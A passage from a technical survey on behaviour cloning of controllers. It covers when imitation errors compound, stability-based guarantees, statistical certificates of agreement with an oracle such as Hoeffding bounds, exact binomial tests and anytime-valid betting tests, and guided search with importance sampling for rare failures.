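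Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They cloned trained neural networks from varying numbers of recorded runs at several horizons. For a given number of runs, a longer horizon did not noticeably increase the learner's shortfall. Longer runs have one advantage, since they contain more labelled steps, but the theorem also compares horizons at a fixed number of runs. Two tasks can't establish that compounding error is rare, but these results show that cloning over long runs does not always produce it.

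### Continuous actions: agreement is never exact

Everything so far relies on actions that can match exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the guarantees of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues both depend on exact matching, which a deterministic oracle with continuous actions rules out. They consider learning an unknown curve, whose slope never exceeds 1, from n exact samples. A learner can reduce its error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its prediction at a new point is wrong with probability 1. Per-step and whole-path agreement are then both zero, so the first-disagreement bound allows any outcome.

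Counting actions within a tolerance as matches does not repair the bound. Suppose a system follows

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

where x is the state and u the action. Left alone, a deviation grows by 10% at each step. The oracle applies u = −0.6x, which halves any deviation. Now compare two learners. One applies u = −0.6x + 0.001. The other ignores the state and always applies u = 0.001. On an oracle run that starts at zero, the state stays at zero, the oracle's action is always 0, and both learners' actions are always 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.01, both learners have perfect whole-path agreement. When they take control from the same starting point, the first settles about 0.002 away from zero. After 100 steps the second is about 138 away.

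The difference between the two lies in how they react to states that the oracle's run doesn't contain. Let $\Delta_t$ be the learner's state minus the oracle's at step t, write a for the system's own growth factor (1.1 here), and let k and k* be the slopes of the two policies. Then the gap obeys both of these equations:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (a + k)\,\Delta_t + \big[\pi(x_t^*) - \pi^*(x_t^*)\big]$$

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (a + k^*)\,\Delta_t + \big[\pi(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t)\big]$$

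In the first equation, the bracketed term is the action error at states on the oracle's run, which developers can measure from recordings, but the factor in front of $\Delta_t$ depends on the learner. In the second, that factor depends on the oracle, which usually controls the system well, but the bracketed term is the error along the learner's run, which recordings don't contain. A small recorded error and a stable oracle are therefore not enough to show that the outcomes will match. Developers need either a stable learner or a measurement of the learner's errors while it is in control.

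### When small errors fade

Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021) analyze this for nonlinear systems in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*. They first assume only a limit on how sensitive the system and the policies are to changes in their inputs. The distance between the two runs, summed over all steps, may then grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the total difference in actions is small.

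Stability improves this. The relevant kind is *incremental stability*, which concerns two runs of the same system instead of one run and a target. In the strong version that Simchowitz and colleagues use, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two runs,

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

The effect of a difference in one action shrinks as the run continues, so its total over all later steps is at most C/(1 − ρ) times the size of the difference. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, that factor is 10, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000.

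Many systems return to their path more slowly than this. Tu and colleagues define a broader property, incremental gain stability, with a parameter a ≥ 1 that records how slowly runs converge (it is unrelated to the growth factor above). If ℓ is the total difference in actions along a run, and ℓ is below 1, the total distance between the learner's and the oracle's states is at most

$$4\gamma\,H^{\,1-1/a}\,\ell^{\,1/a}$$

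where γ is a constant of the system. For a *contracting* system, in which any two runs approach each other exponentially fast, a = 1 and the horizon drops out. Tu and colleagues also construct a family of systems whose pull towards zero weakens as the state gets close to zero. One member has a = 2. For H = 100 and ℓ = 0.01, the expression without its constant 4γ is 0.01 when a = 1 and 1 when a = 2. The same disagreement in actions allows a hundred times as much drift, before counting any difference in γ.

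These bounds limit distances between states, but developers usually care about something else, such as clearance from an obstacle. Tu and colleagues show that the bounds carry over to any quantity that changes at a limited rate as the states change. Collision is not such a quantity, because it either happens or doesn't, but its frequency can still be bounded if the oracle keeps enough clearance. If the oracle always passes at least 0.5 metres from the obstacle, the learner must deviate from the oracle's path by at least that much to hit it. If the learner's largest deviation in each run averages 0.01 metres, this can happen in at most 2% of runs, because a larger share would push the average above 0.01. There would be no useful guarantee if the oracle passed within a centimetre of the obstacle.

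To obtain these results, Tu and colleagues restrict training to learners that keep the system incrementally stable. They tested the idea on their tunable family of systems and on a simulated four-legged robot, and report that the amount of data needed varied with the oracle's stability as the theory predicts. Their method assumes that developers know the system's dynamics, because otherwise they can't directly check whether a candidate learner is stable.

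### Exponential errors in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the dynamics are unknown, cloning can produce errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even under conditions that look favourable. In their setting, the system is stable if the controller does nothing, the oracle also keeps it stable, and both the system and the oracle are smooth and deterministic.

The construction has two possible systems, each with its own oracle, and a state with two coordinates. The two systems behave identically on the second coordinate, and so do the two oracles. The oracles' runs near the origin never leave that coordinate, so a learner cannot determine from the recordings which system it is controlling.

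A learner that copies the oracle on the second coordinate must still respond to deviations in the first with some strength b. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies such a deviation by 1.5 + b in the first system and by b − 0.875 in the second. The first oracle uses b = −1.5 and the second uses b = 0.875, so each cancels its own system's deviations in one step. A learner that doesn't know which system it faces can't choose a b that shrinks deviations in both. The best compromise, b = −0.3125, makes both factors 1.1875 in size, so a deviation grows about 244-fold in 32 steps.

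Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but a learner that does nothing fails to copy the oracle on the second coordinate, where the recordings show exactly what the oracle does. A learner that agrees well with the oracle on recorded runs will make at least one of the two systems unstable.

The construction also needs a small initial error for the system to amplify. Half of the runs start in a separate region where the oracle's action follows a complicated curve. The oracle's first action in these runs brings the state exactly to zero. The learner can only approximate the curve, so its first action leaves a small error in the first coordinate, and no recording shows how to correct it.

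The resulting theorem compares two quantities. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the order of action error that a good algorithm can reach on the oracle's runs after n recordings. For any algorithm that returns a smooth learner, either deterministic or with the same random noise in every state, there is a system in the family on which the expected extra cost is at least a constant times

$$\min\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\ \text{a cap set by the learner's smoothness}\}$$

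Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 131. Besides cloning, the theorem covers algorithms that know the reward, as long as they learn only from the recordings and can't experiment on the system. If the system is unstable without control and its state has enough dimensions, the factor becomes $2^H$, which passes 1,000 after ten steps. It then applies to every learner, however complicated, even one that remembers the whole run.

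These are worst-case results about systems built to be difficult, so they don't predict exponential growth in Walker2d or on a particular robot. But they do refute the general argument that a stable system, a stable oracle and a low recorded error are sufficient. Tu and colleagues' guarantees still hold because they assume known dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues agree that a developer who knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by searching only among stabilising learners, although the search might take too long to be practical. They also prove that if a learner keeps the system incrementally stable, it performs worse than the oracle by at most its action error on the oracle's runs times a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon.

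### Whether recorded scores predict performance in control

Developers often use the score on held-out recordings to decide when to stop training or which version to deploy. Simchowitz and colleagues trained a neural network by ordinary cloning on their difficult stable system. At intervals during one training run, they measured the network's error on held-out oracle data and its largest deviation when it controlled the system for 32 steps. The oracle keeps this deviation at zero. As training went on, the held-out error fell but the deviation rose, so a developer who picked the version with the best held-out score would have picked one of the worst controllers.

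They also tried controllers that do not imitate the oracle. One sent random noise to the system and another did nothing. Both would have scored badly on any measure of agreement with the oracle, and both deviated more than the learned policies at first. But their deviations did not accumulate, because the system is stable on its own, and over longer runs they did better than every learned policy.

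This is one artificial system, chosen because theory predicted problems there. It proves that the relationship between recorded score and performance can reverse, but doesn't establish how often that happens. The comparisons in the previous section, such as Dmitruka and Freivalds' two power-grid controllers, also show that higher agreement doesn't always mean better performance, but none of them includes enough learners to estimate a correlation.

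The experiments also suggest that recorded scores are more trustworthy for some kinds of learner. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, deviated less than ordinary cloning on the difficult system. *Action chunking*, in which the learner plans several actions and carries them out without observing the state in between, reduced the deviation further and avoided exponential growth. Between observations, the learner can't react to a deviation in a way that makes it worse, and a stable system moves back towards its path. In a system like the one with growth factor 1.1, the deviation would grow during that time instead.

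The other remedy is to change the recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the oracle's runs are sufficiently spread out, ordinary cloning works even when the system would be unstable without control. The oracle must still keep the system incrementally stable, both policies must be smooth, and the recorded error must already be small. The learner's extra loss when it controls the system is then at most proportional to the horizon times the recorded error, plus a term for states near the edge of the recorded region. Adding random noise to the oracle's actions can provide this spread if the actions can push the state in every direction. The recordings then show how the oracle corrects small deviations, so a learner that would make them worse gets a bad score. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025),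 studies both remedies because the lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues show that changing the training procedure alone can't solve the problem.

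## How many agreeing runs support a guarantee

The previous section's bounds on outcomes depend on the true whole-path agreement W, but a test only shows how many of a finite number of runs agreed. A *certificate* is a lower limit for W based on that count, stated with explicit assumptions and a confidence level. Hertneck and colleagues give a complete example for their simulated chemical reactor, with enough numbers to check the arithmetic.

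### An oracle with room for error

At each step, the reactor's model predictive controller searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes its objective function while staying within every limit. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from the new state. Each plan covers 180 steps. The coolant flow must stay between 0 and 2 units, and both state variables must stay within 0.2 of their targets.

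If the cheapest plan runs right along a limit, a copy with a slightly different flow can cross it. Hertneck and colleagues therefore chose a margin of 0.0051 units of flow and designed the oracle to tolerate any error up to that size at every step. One such error moves the next state by less than 0.00003, but errors at many steps can add up. To leave room for them, the oracle plans with limits that become stricter further ahead. At step k of the plan, the permitted range of states shrinks by the fraction

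$$\epsilon_k = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

Here ε is 0.0022, and ρ, which measures how fast a suitable correction brings two nearby runs together, is 0.9913. The range shrinks by 0.2% at the first step and by about 27% at the last, so a limit of 0.2 becomes about 0.145. In a much longer plan, the shrinkage would level off at about 50%, because the effect of old errors fades.

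Hertneck and colleagues prove that this oracle never breaks a limit and always reaches the neighbourhood of the target, as long as the error in the flow stays within the margin of 0.0051. The proof therefore also covers any network whose flow is always that close to the oracle's. The margin is only about 0.26% of the full range of the flow, but a network can learn to meet it. An earlier design method would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which is too small for any training method to reach.

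### The reactor test

It remained to show that the network stayed within the margin. Hertneck and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Draw a starting state at random, uniformly from all states where the oracle can find a valid plan.
2. Let the network control the simulated reactor until it enters a small region around the target, where a simple linear controller with its own proof can take over.
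3. At every state along the way, compute the oracle's flow and compare it with the network's.
4. Count the run as a success only if the difference never exceeds 0.0051.

The share of successes estimates how often the learner stays within a tolerance of the oracle along the whole path of its own runs. This partly answers Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues (2022), who class the method as a variant of cloning in *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning* and warn that its errors will compound. Cloning may need more training data, but the test used the network's own runs, so any large error during a run would have counted against it.

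Let Ŵ be the share of successes in N independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it is likely to be from the true value:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat W - W| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for t gives the lower limit

$$W \ \ge\ \hat W - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with confidence 1 − δ. Hertneck and colleagues wanted W to be at least 99%, with 99% confidence. They report that the check passed at 34,980 runs with Ŵ = 0.9987. The square root is then 0.0087025, and subtracting it from 0.9987 leaves 0.9899975, which falls just short of 0.99. The discrepancy comes from rounding. The check passes with up to 45 runs outside the margin, and 45 failures give a share of 0.99871.

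So about 45 runs left the margin. Hertneck and colleagues do not report how those runs ended, but leaving the margin need not mean failure. Their proof shows that errors within the margin are safe, but it does not cover larger ones. A run counts as outside even if the flow was off by 0.0052 at a single step and the reactor settled normally. The certified 99% is therefore a lower limit on the probability of a safe run.

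The whole procedure, including the generation of the training data, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

### The exact calculation needs far fewer runs

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for much more variation than occurs when nearly every run succeeds. For a count of successes and failures, the binomial distribution gives the exact answer. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a disagreement rate of q or more and will accept at most m runs outside the margin. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derive sample sizes from the condition

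$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{N}{i}\,q^i(1-q)^{N-i}\ \le\ \delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a learner with disagreement rate q passes by luck. When m = 0, it reduces to $(1-q)^N$. For q = 1% and δ = 1%, N must be at least 459, since $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01. Under Hertneck and colleagues' formula, the same conclusion requires 26,492 runs, even if every run agrees.

| Runs allowed outside the margin | Runs needed, exact binomial | Runs needed, Hoeffding | Chance that the reactor network passes the exact test |
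|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 26,492 | 55% |
| 1 | 662 | 26,692 | 79% |
| 2 | 838 | 26,891 | 90% |
| 3 | 1,001 | 27,089 | 96% |

Passing any test in the table certifies 99% agreement at 99% confidence. The last column assumes the network's true disagreement rate is 45 in 34,980. At that rate, the network would fail the smallest test nearly half the time, so that test is a poor choice for it. A test of 1,001 runs with three allowed failures would very probably have given the developers the same certificate with 3% of the runs they used.

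The gap widens as the target gets stricter, because the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/q with the exact method and 1/q² with Hoeffding's. Certifying 99.9% takes 4,603 runs without a failure by the exact method and about 2.6 million by Hoeffding's.

The exact method also gives a stronger guarantee from the same runs that Hertneck and colleagues used. For a fixed test of 34,980 runs with 45 outside the margin, it gives 99% confidence that at least about 99.8% of runs fall within the margin.

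### What the certificate takes for granted

The starting states of the test runs must be drawn independently from the same distribution that will apply in use. The simulated reactor has no random disturbances, so a given starting state always leads to the same run. The 0.13% of runs that left the margin correspond to roughly 0.13% of the possible starting states, from which the network leaves the margin every time. An operator who restarted the reactor from the same one of these states each morning would see the same excursion every day. The certificate gives a probability for a random start, and its confidence level accounts only for the chance that the test runs were unrepresentative.

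A bound on the network's error at every state would remove the dependence on starting states. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) derives such a bound from how densely the training examples cover the states and how fast each controller's action can change from state to state. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) designs the training to meet a chosen error bound, and *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) verifies the error of a small network with 177 parameters.

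The test runs used the same model that the oracle uses for planning. If the real reactor heats up faster than the model predicts, the network can match the oracle perfectly and both can still break a limit. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) covers a later version of the method that adds model mismatch to the pass criterion. The oracle must then tolerate the network's error and the model's error together.

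The proof that small errors are harmless applies to this oracle, which plans under stricter limits. It requires that nearby runs can be brought together, a property Hertneck and colleagues checked numerically on a grid of states and actions.

### When the oracle has no proven margin

Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, used the same statistical check on a power tool that tightens bolts with rapid rotary blows. Their oracle took 116 milliseconds on average to choose a motor torque, and the tool needs a new one every millisecond. They trained a network to copy it and ran 35,000 simulated trajectories. In 97.99% of them, the network's outputs stayed within 2% of the oracle's, measured against the full range of each output. Subtracting 0.0087 gives a certified 97% at 99% confidence, and the arithmetic is correct.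 (The exact binomial method would give about 97.8%.)

The certificate covers only whether the policy's actions match the oracle's. Benazet and colleagues chose the 2% threshold without proving that the tool can tolerate errors of that size. Their oracle also treats the limit on the hammer's movement as soft, meaning that a plan may exceed it but is penalized for doing so. The oracle can therefore always find a plan, but even perfect agreement with it would not prove that the hammer stays within its limit.

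The evidence about outcomes comes from separate experiments. In a simulation of 40 blows, the network and the oracle both stayed within the limit, while the tool's existing speed controller repeatedly violated it. On the real tool, the network tracked its target more closely than the speed controller did, but settled at an angle of about 0.16 radians instead of 0.2. Benazet and colleagues attribute this error to a probable mismatch between the model and the hardware, which agreement in simulation can't reveal. Resistance was moderate in that experiment and neither controller reached the limit, so it did not test whether the network would stay within the limit under harder conditions.

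One way to do without a margin is to test outcomes directly. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, trained a learner to copy a predictive controller that steers a kite towing a boat. The wind varies, the sensors are noisy, and the controller's model simplifies both. Karg and colleagues argue that nobody can generally calculate an upper limit for each of these errors in a nonlinear system, so they simulate the learner and record whether it breaks a constraint. The binomial calculation is the same, except that it counts runs that break a constraint instead of runs that leave the margin.

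This approach is simpler, needs no oracle during the test, and does not reject runs that differ from the oracle but end well. But the guarantee covers only the number of steps simulated. In the reactor, a proof shows that a run that stays within the margin until it reaches the target region is safe from then on.

Another approach is to make the oracle easier to copy. A predictive controller for a linear system with hard limits divides the possible states into many regions and applies a linear rule in each. Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control*, show a two-dimensional example with 261 regions and warn that a learner that misses a switch between rules may become unstable. They replace the hard limits with a penalty that rises steeply near those limits, which smooths the switches. If the oracle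 and the learner are both stable, and the learner matches both the oracle's actions and how those actions change with the state, the learner's runs stay close to the oracle's.

### Checking again after more runs

When the check failed, Hertneck and colleagues added test runs and checked again. If it still failed at a maximum number of runs, they retrained the network and started over. Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence for a single check with the number of runs fixed in advance, but by itself it does not give that confidence for a procedure that stops at the first success.

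Suppose a learner's true agreement is slightly below 99%, and the developer treats the table above as a series of chances to pass the exact test. The developer stops if there are no failures in 459 runs, otherwise continues to 662 runs and stops if there is at most one failure, and so on. Each of the four checks has a false-pass rate of about 1%, but the chance of passing at least one is about 2.4%. With no limit on the number of checks, a learner close enough to 99% would almost certainly pass eventually.

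This flaw does not matter for the reactor, because Hoeffding's formula is so conservative that a network with less than 99% agreement would have had almost no chance of passing. Even if Hertneck and colleagues had checked after every run, the total chance of a false pass by run 34,980 would be below 1 in 10⁸⁰ under the binomial distribution. A thousand rounds of retraining would not change that noticeably. But the sharper figure of 99.8% needs correcting, because the test stopped at a favourable moment. Dividing the permitted 1% error among all possible stopping points, with less for each later one, reduces the figure to about 99.7%.

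A more efficient correction treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that agreement is 99% or less. The developer starts with a stake of 1, then multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 after each run that agrees and by 0.1 after each run that disagrees. If the claim is true, the stake cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many times the developer checks. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 100 and certify more than 99% agreement at 99% confidence.

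This test takes 509 runs if there are no disagreements, 50 more than the fixed test. Each disagreement adds about 254 runs. A network as good as the reactor's would need about 760 runs on average. The developer has to choose the assumed agreement rate, here 0.999, before the test starts. A value far from the learner's real agreement rate makes the test slower but still valid.

Tests of this kind are called *anytime-valid*. Some produce a *confidence sequence*, which *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) defines as a series of ranges, one for each sample count, that has a high probability of containing the true mean at every count. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines the betting method with simulator results so that developers need fewer physical runs to estimate a robot's average performance.

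### Choosing among several learners

Developers often train many networks and keep the one that does best. If 100 networks each have true agreement just below 99% and take a test with a 1% false-pass rate, about one will pass. The standard correction divides the allowed false-pass rate δ by the number of candidates M. The number of runs required grows only with the logarithm of M/δ. With no failures allowed, certifying 99% agreement takes 459 runs for a single candidate, 688 runs each for 10 candidates, and 917 each for 100.

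Karg and colleagues prove that all the candidates can be tested on the same scenarios. Their candidates could differ in how far the oracle stays from its limits while planning. The developer draws one set of starting states, winds and sensor errors, tests every candidate on it, and can pick any that passes, but has to fix the list of candidates before seeing the results.

Retraining after a failure breaks that condition, because the new network may depend on the runs that its predecessor failed. Alamo and colleagues require a fresh set of test runs for each attempt. They also divide the permitted error among the attempts, for instance by giving attempt k the share

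$$\delta_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}\,\delta$$

These shares add up to δ even if the attempts go on forever. To certify 99% at 99% confidence with no failures allowed, their formula requires 511 runs on the first attempt and 971 on the tenth. Step 6 of the algorithm by Hertneck and colleagues repeats the training after a failed validation. If they had used the exact test instead of Hoeffding's inequality, the way to handle that step would have been to split δ like this.

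Alamo and colleagues also warn against requiring zero failures when no candidate is perfect. In their example, the best possible design fails 7.4% of the time, which meets the target of at most 10%. But with the shares above and their δ of 0.01%, the chance that any attempt ever passes a zero-failure test is about 0.2%, because the tests grow longer with each attempt. They instead allow more failures in the later tests.

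Developers may also want to choose the tolerance after seeing how large the errors were. They don't need a correction for this if the candidate tolerances are nested. A network that stays within 0.004 of the oracle also stays within 0.005, so a test that wrongly certifies any tolerance also wrongly certifies the largest one the network fails to meet. The chance of wrongly certifying any tolerance is therefore no higher than the chance of wrongly certifying that one. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses this kind of nesting to monitor a grid of safety margins while a system is running, without multiplying the error rate by the number of margins.

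### When every run is expensive

Testers can do thousands of runs in a simulator, but often manage only 10 to 60 on physical robots. If the policy agrees with the oracle throughout each of 10 runs, we can be 99% confident that it agrees along the whole path in at least 63% of runs. With 50 such runs, the lower bound rises to 91%. Both bounds are much weaker than the "100% agreement" that a developer might report for the same runs.

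Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed STEP, a sequential test that compares the success rates of two policies using such small samples. The developer sets the permitted error rate and a maximum number of trials, and after each pair of trials the test either identifies the better policy or continues. In their experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Adding trials to a conventional fixed-size test after an unclear result invalidates the test, as Snyder and colleagues point out, and rechecking the fixed Hoeffding bound is the same mistake.

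A developer comparing a learner with its oracle could use STEP only to find out whether one is better. If the test reaches its maximum number of trials without a decision, the two may perform equally well, or there may have been too few trials to detect the difference. To certify the learner as a replacement, the developer would have to state in advance how much worse than the oracle it may be, and then collect enough runs to rule out a larger gap.

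## Rare states that typical runs miss

The cart's learner would pass a test for 99% agreement, because it differs from the oracle in only 1 run in 1,000. That run ends in a collision, but a test of 500 random runs would show no disagreement 61% of the time, since $0.999^{500}$ is about 0.61. The developers would need 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement.

### The cost of waiting for a failure

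Ruling out a small failure rate e takes about 3/e runs without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 4.6/e at 99%, by the binomial formula in the previous section.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should deploy the car only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident. It would have to repeat the test for each new version of the software.

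Measuring a rate takes even more runs than ruling one out. If an event has probability $e$, an estimate of its rate from $N$ random runs has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{eN}$, so reducing that error to 10% takes about $100/e$ runs. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is 100 billion runs, the figure that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives for language models.

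### Why averages barely move

The cart's learner has a per-step agreement of 99.999%. Suppose the developers also have a second learner, which brakes for every obstacle but coasts instead of accelerating at the last step of every run. This doesn't affect the outcome, but it lowers the second learner's per-step agreement to 99% and its whole-path agreement to zero. The first learner scores higher on both measures even though it is the one that crashes.

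Cloning has the same weakness, because the obstacle accounts for only one recorded step in 100,000. The VIPER algorithm gives extra weight to states where a wrong action has serious consequences, but only if those states appear in its data.

Average reward includes the penalty for collisions, but a small test estimates that average badly. Suppose each run earns 1, a collision subtracts 10,000, and the learner collides once in every 1,000 runs. Its true average is then −9 per run. In a test of 500 runs, the measured average is 1 if there are no collisions, −19 if there is one and −39 if there are two. The most likely result is 1, which makes the learner look perfect, and no possible result is close to −9.

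### Learning from weaker versions of the same policy

Uesato and colleagues showed that this problem affects real learned policies, and that a tester can often find the failures much faster by choosing which situations to test. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in simulation, either to keep a humanoid body with 21 controllable joint movements from falling or to drive a car around a randomly generated track without hitting a wall. There was no oracle, so the tests looked for failures instead of disagreements.

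For each agent, we averaged the number of runs needed to find a failure over repeated searches. The table gives the median of these averages across five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |

The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 runs. Random testing would need about 330,000 runs, more than it trained for, to have a 95% chance of producing even one fall. A test of 10,000 random runs would produce no falls 91% of the time.

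The guided search uses a *failure predictor*, a small neural network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition, such as a pose or a track shape. The difficulty is that the network needs examples of failures to learn from, and the finished agent hardly ever fails. Earlier versions of the agent failed much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used those:

1. During training, record the starting condition of each run, which version of the agent was in control, how much random noise was added to its actions, and whether it failed.
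2. Discard the earliest part of training, when the agent failed at almost everything.
3. Train the predictor on the remaining records. Its inputs are the starting condition and the description of the agent, and its output is a probability of failure.
4. To test the finished agent, draw many starting conditions at random (10,000 for the humanoid, 1,000 for driving) and run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.
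5. Repeat step 4 with new starting conditions until the agent fails.

The guided search saves time because the predictor can score thousands of starting conditions far faster than the simulator can run them. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, compared with 6 minutes for the guided search plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which reruns the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this method needed a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starting conditions and still failed on others, so the method found nothing until it fell back on random testing.

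### From finding a failure to estimating its frequency

A single failure proves that the agent can fail, but not how often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats estimating rare events and exploring them as separate stages. The failure rate in the guided search can't be used directly as the agent's failure rate, because the search is designed to pick dangerous starting conditions.

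*Importance sampling* corrects for this. Let P(x) be the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use, and Q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. Each run gets the weight $w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$, and the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it didn't. For example, a tester might put an obstacle in half of the cart's runs instead of 1 in 1,000. Each run with an obstacle then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 500 runs, about 250 end in a collision, and the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 500 = 0.001, which is correct. Its relative error is typically about 4.5%. Random testing would need about 500,000 runs to be as accurate.

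The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average if the tester repeated the whole test many times. If f(x) is the true probability of failure from x, the expected contribution of one run is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = p$$

Q cancels, so a poor predictor does not bias the result, provided that Q gives nonzero probability to every starting condition from which the agent can fail in ordinary use.

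A poor predictor can still make the estimate useless. Suppose it wrongly rates obstacles as safe, and the tester includes one in just 1 of every 10,000 runs. Each such run now has a weight of 10. About 95% of 500-run tests contain no obstacle and give an estimate of zero. Most of the others contain one run with an obstacle and give an estimate of 0.02, 20 times too high. The average over all tests is still 0.001, but that doesn't help developers who run only one test.

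Uesato and colleagues calculated that the sampling distribution Q with the smallest error picks each starting condition x in proportion to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, so the best test set also includes less dangerous cases. Relative to P, a start with a 1% chance of failure gets a tenth of the weight of a start where failure is certain, rather than the hundredth it would get if weighted by f itself. The true f is unknown, so they used the predictor's output instead. To sample from this Q, they drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk.

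They then measured how many runs were needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of tests. For driving, the guided method needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the guided method needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. The reduction is much smaller than in the search for a single failure, because an accurate estimate requires sampling from all the important ways of failing, whereas the search can stop at the first failure.

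They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method selected an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not necessarily the safest.

### The main assumption

The predictor only works if weaker versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the finished one. It doesn't have to predict how often the finished agent fails. If every starting condition became 1,000 times safer during training, a predictor that didn't account for this would still rank the conditions correctly, and the weights would correct the estimate. The method doesn't work if the finished agent fails in a new way. For example, if early versions of the cart braked for obstacles and a later version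 did not, the records from early training would direct the tester away from the fault.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that their predictor covered the possible failures well, because a badly neglected failure would have made the estimates erratic. That argument is weak on its own, since the estimates can also look stable when a test misses a failure entirely. But they also checked the estimates against 5 million random driving runs and 20 million random humanoid runs, which is much stronger evidence. This check was possible only because the simulators needed little compute and the failures were not extremely rare. They also suggest running random testing alongside the guided method, which at worst doubles the compute needed and protects against a bad predictor when failures are common enough for random testing to find.

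### Searching for disagreement with an oracle

The tester can use the same method to look for disagreement. The tester sets $c_i$ to 1 if the learner and the oracle disagree at any step of run i, and the weighted average then estimates 1 − W, the share of runs with a disagreement. If both policies are deterministic, it doesn't matter which one controls the run, for the reason Abdelzad and colleagues gave. DAgger already produces the training data for the predictor, since each round records which states an earlier learner visited and whether the oracle would have acted differently.

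Disagreement with the oracle gives the search more information than failure does. Checking for failure gives one yes-or-no result at the end of a run, while the oracle allows a comparison at every step. When actions are quantities, the comparison is also graded. If the tolerance is 0.01, a state with a gap of 0.008 is a more promising place to search than one with a gap of 0.001, even though neither counts as a disagreement. Uesato and colleagues had to learn from weaker agents partly because the classical methods for rare events need a graded score, which a simple record of whether the agent fell does not provide.

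If the tester can query the oracle at any state, they don't need to run the simulator. They can choose a position, a speed and an obstacle, query both controllers, and compare the actions. This could find the cart's fault in a handful of queries. But some disagreements may occur in states the cart can't reach, such as full speed at the start of the track, and these have no consequences. The tester also can't easily calculate a weight for a state in the middle of a run, because its probability depends on everything that happened earlier. To estimate the rate of disagreement, they need complete runs from known starting conditions.

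Many of the disagreements will be harmless. To check whether one is, the tester can let each controller finish the run from the point of disagreement and compare the outcomes, if the simulator can start from any state. A search for disagreement also misses every fault the two controllers share, so it can't replace a search for failures.

### Retraining on what the search finds

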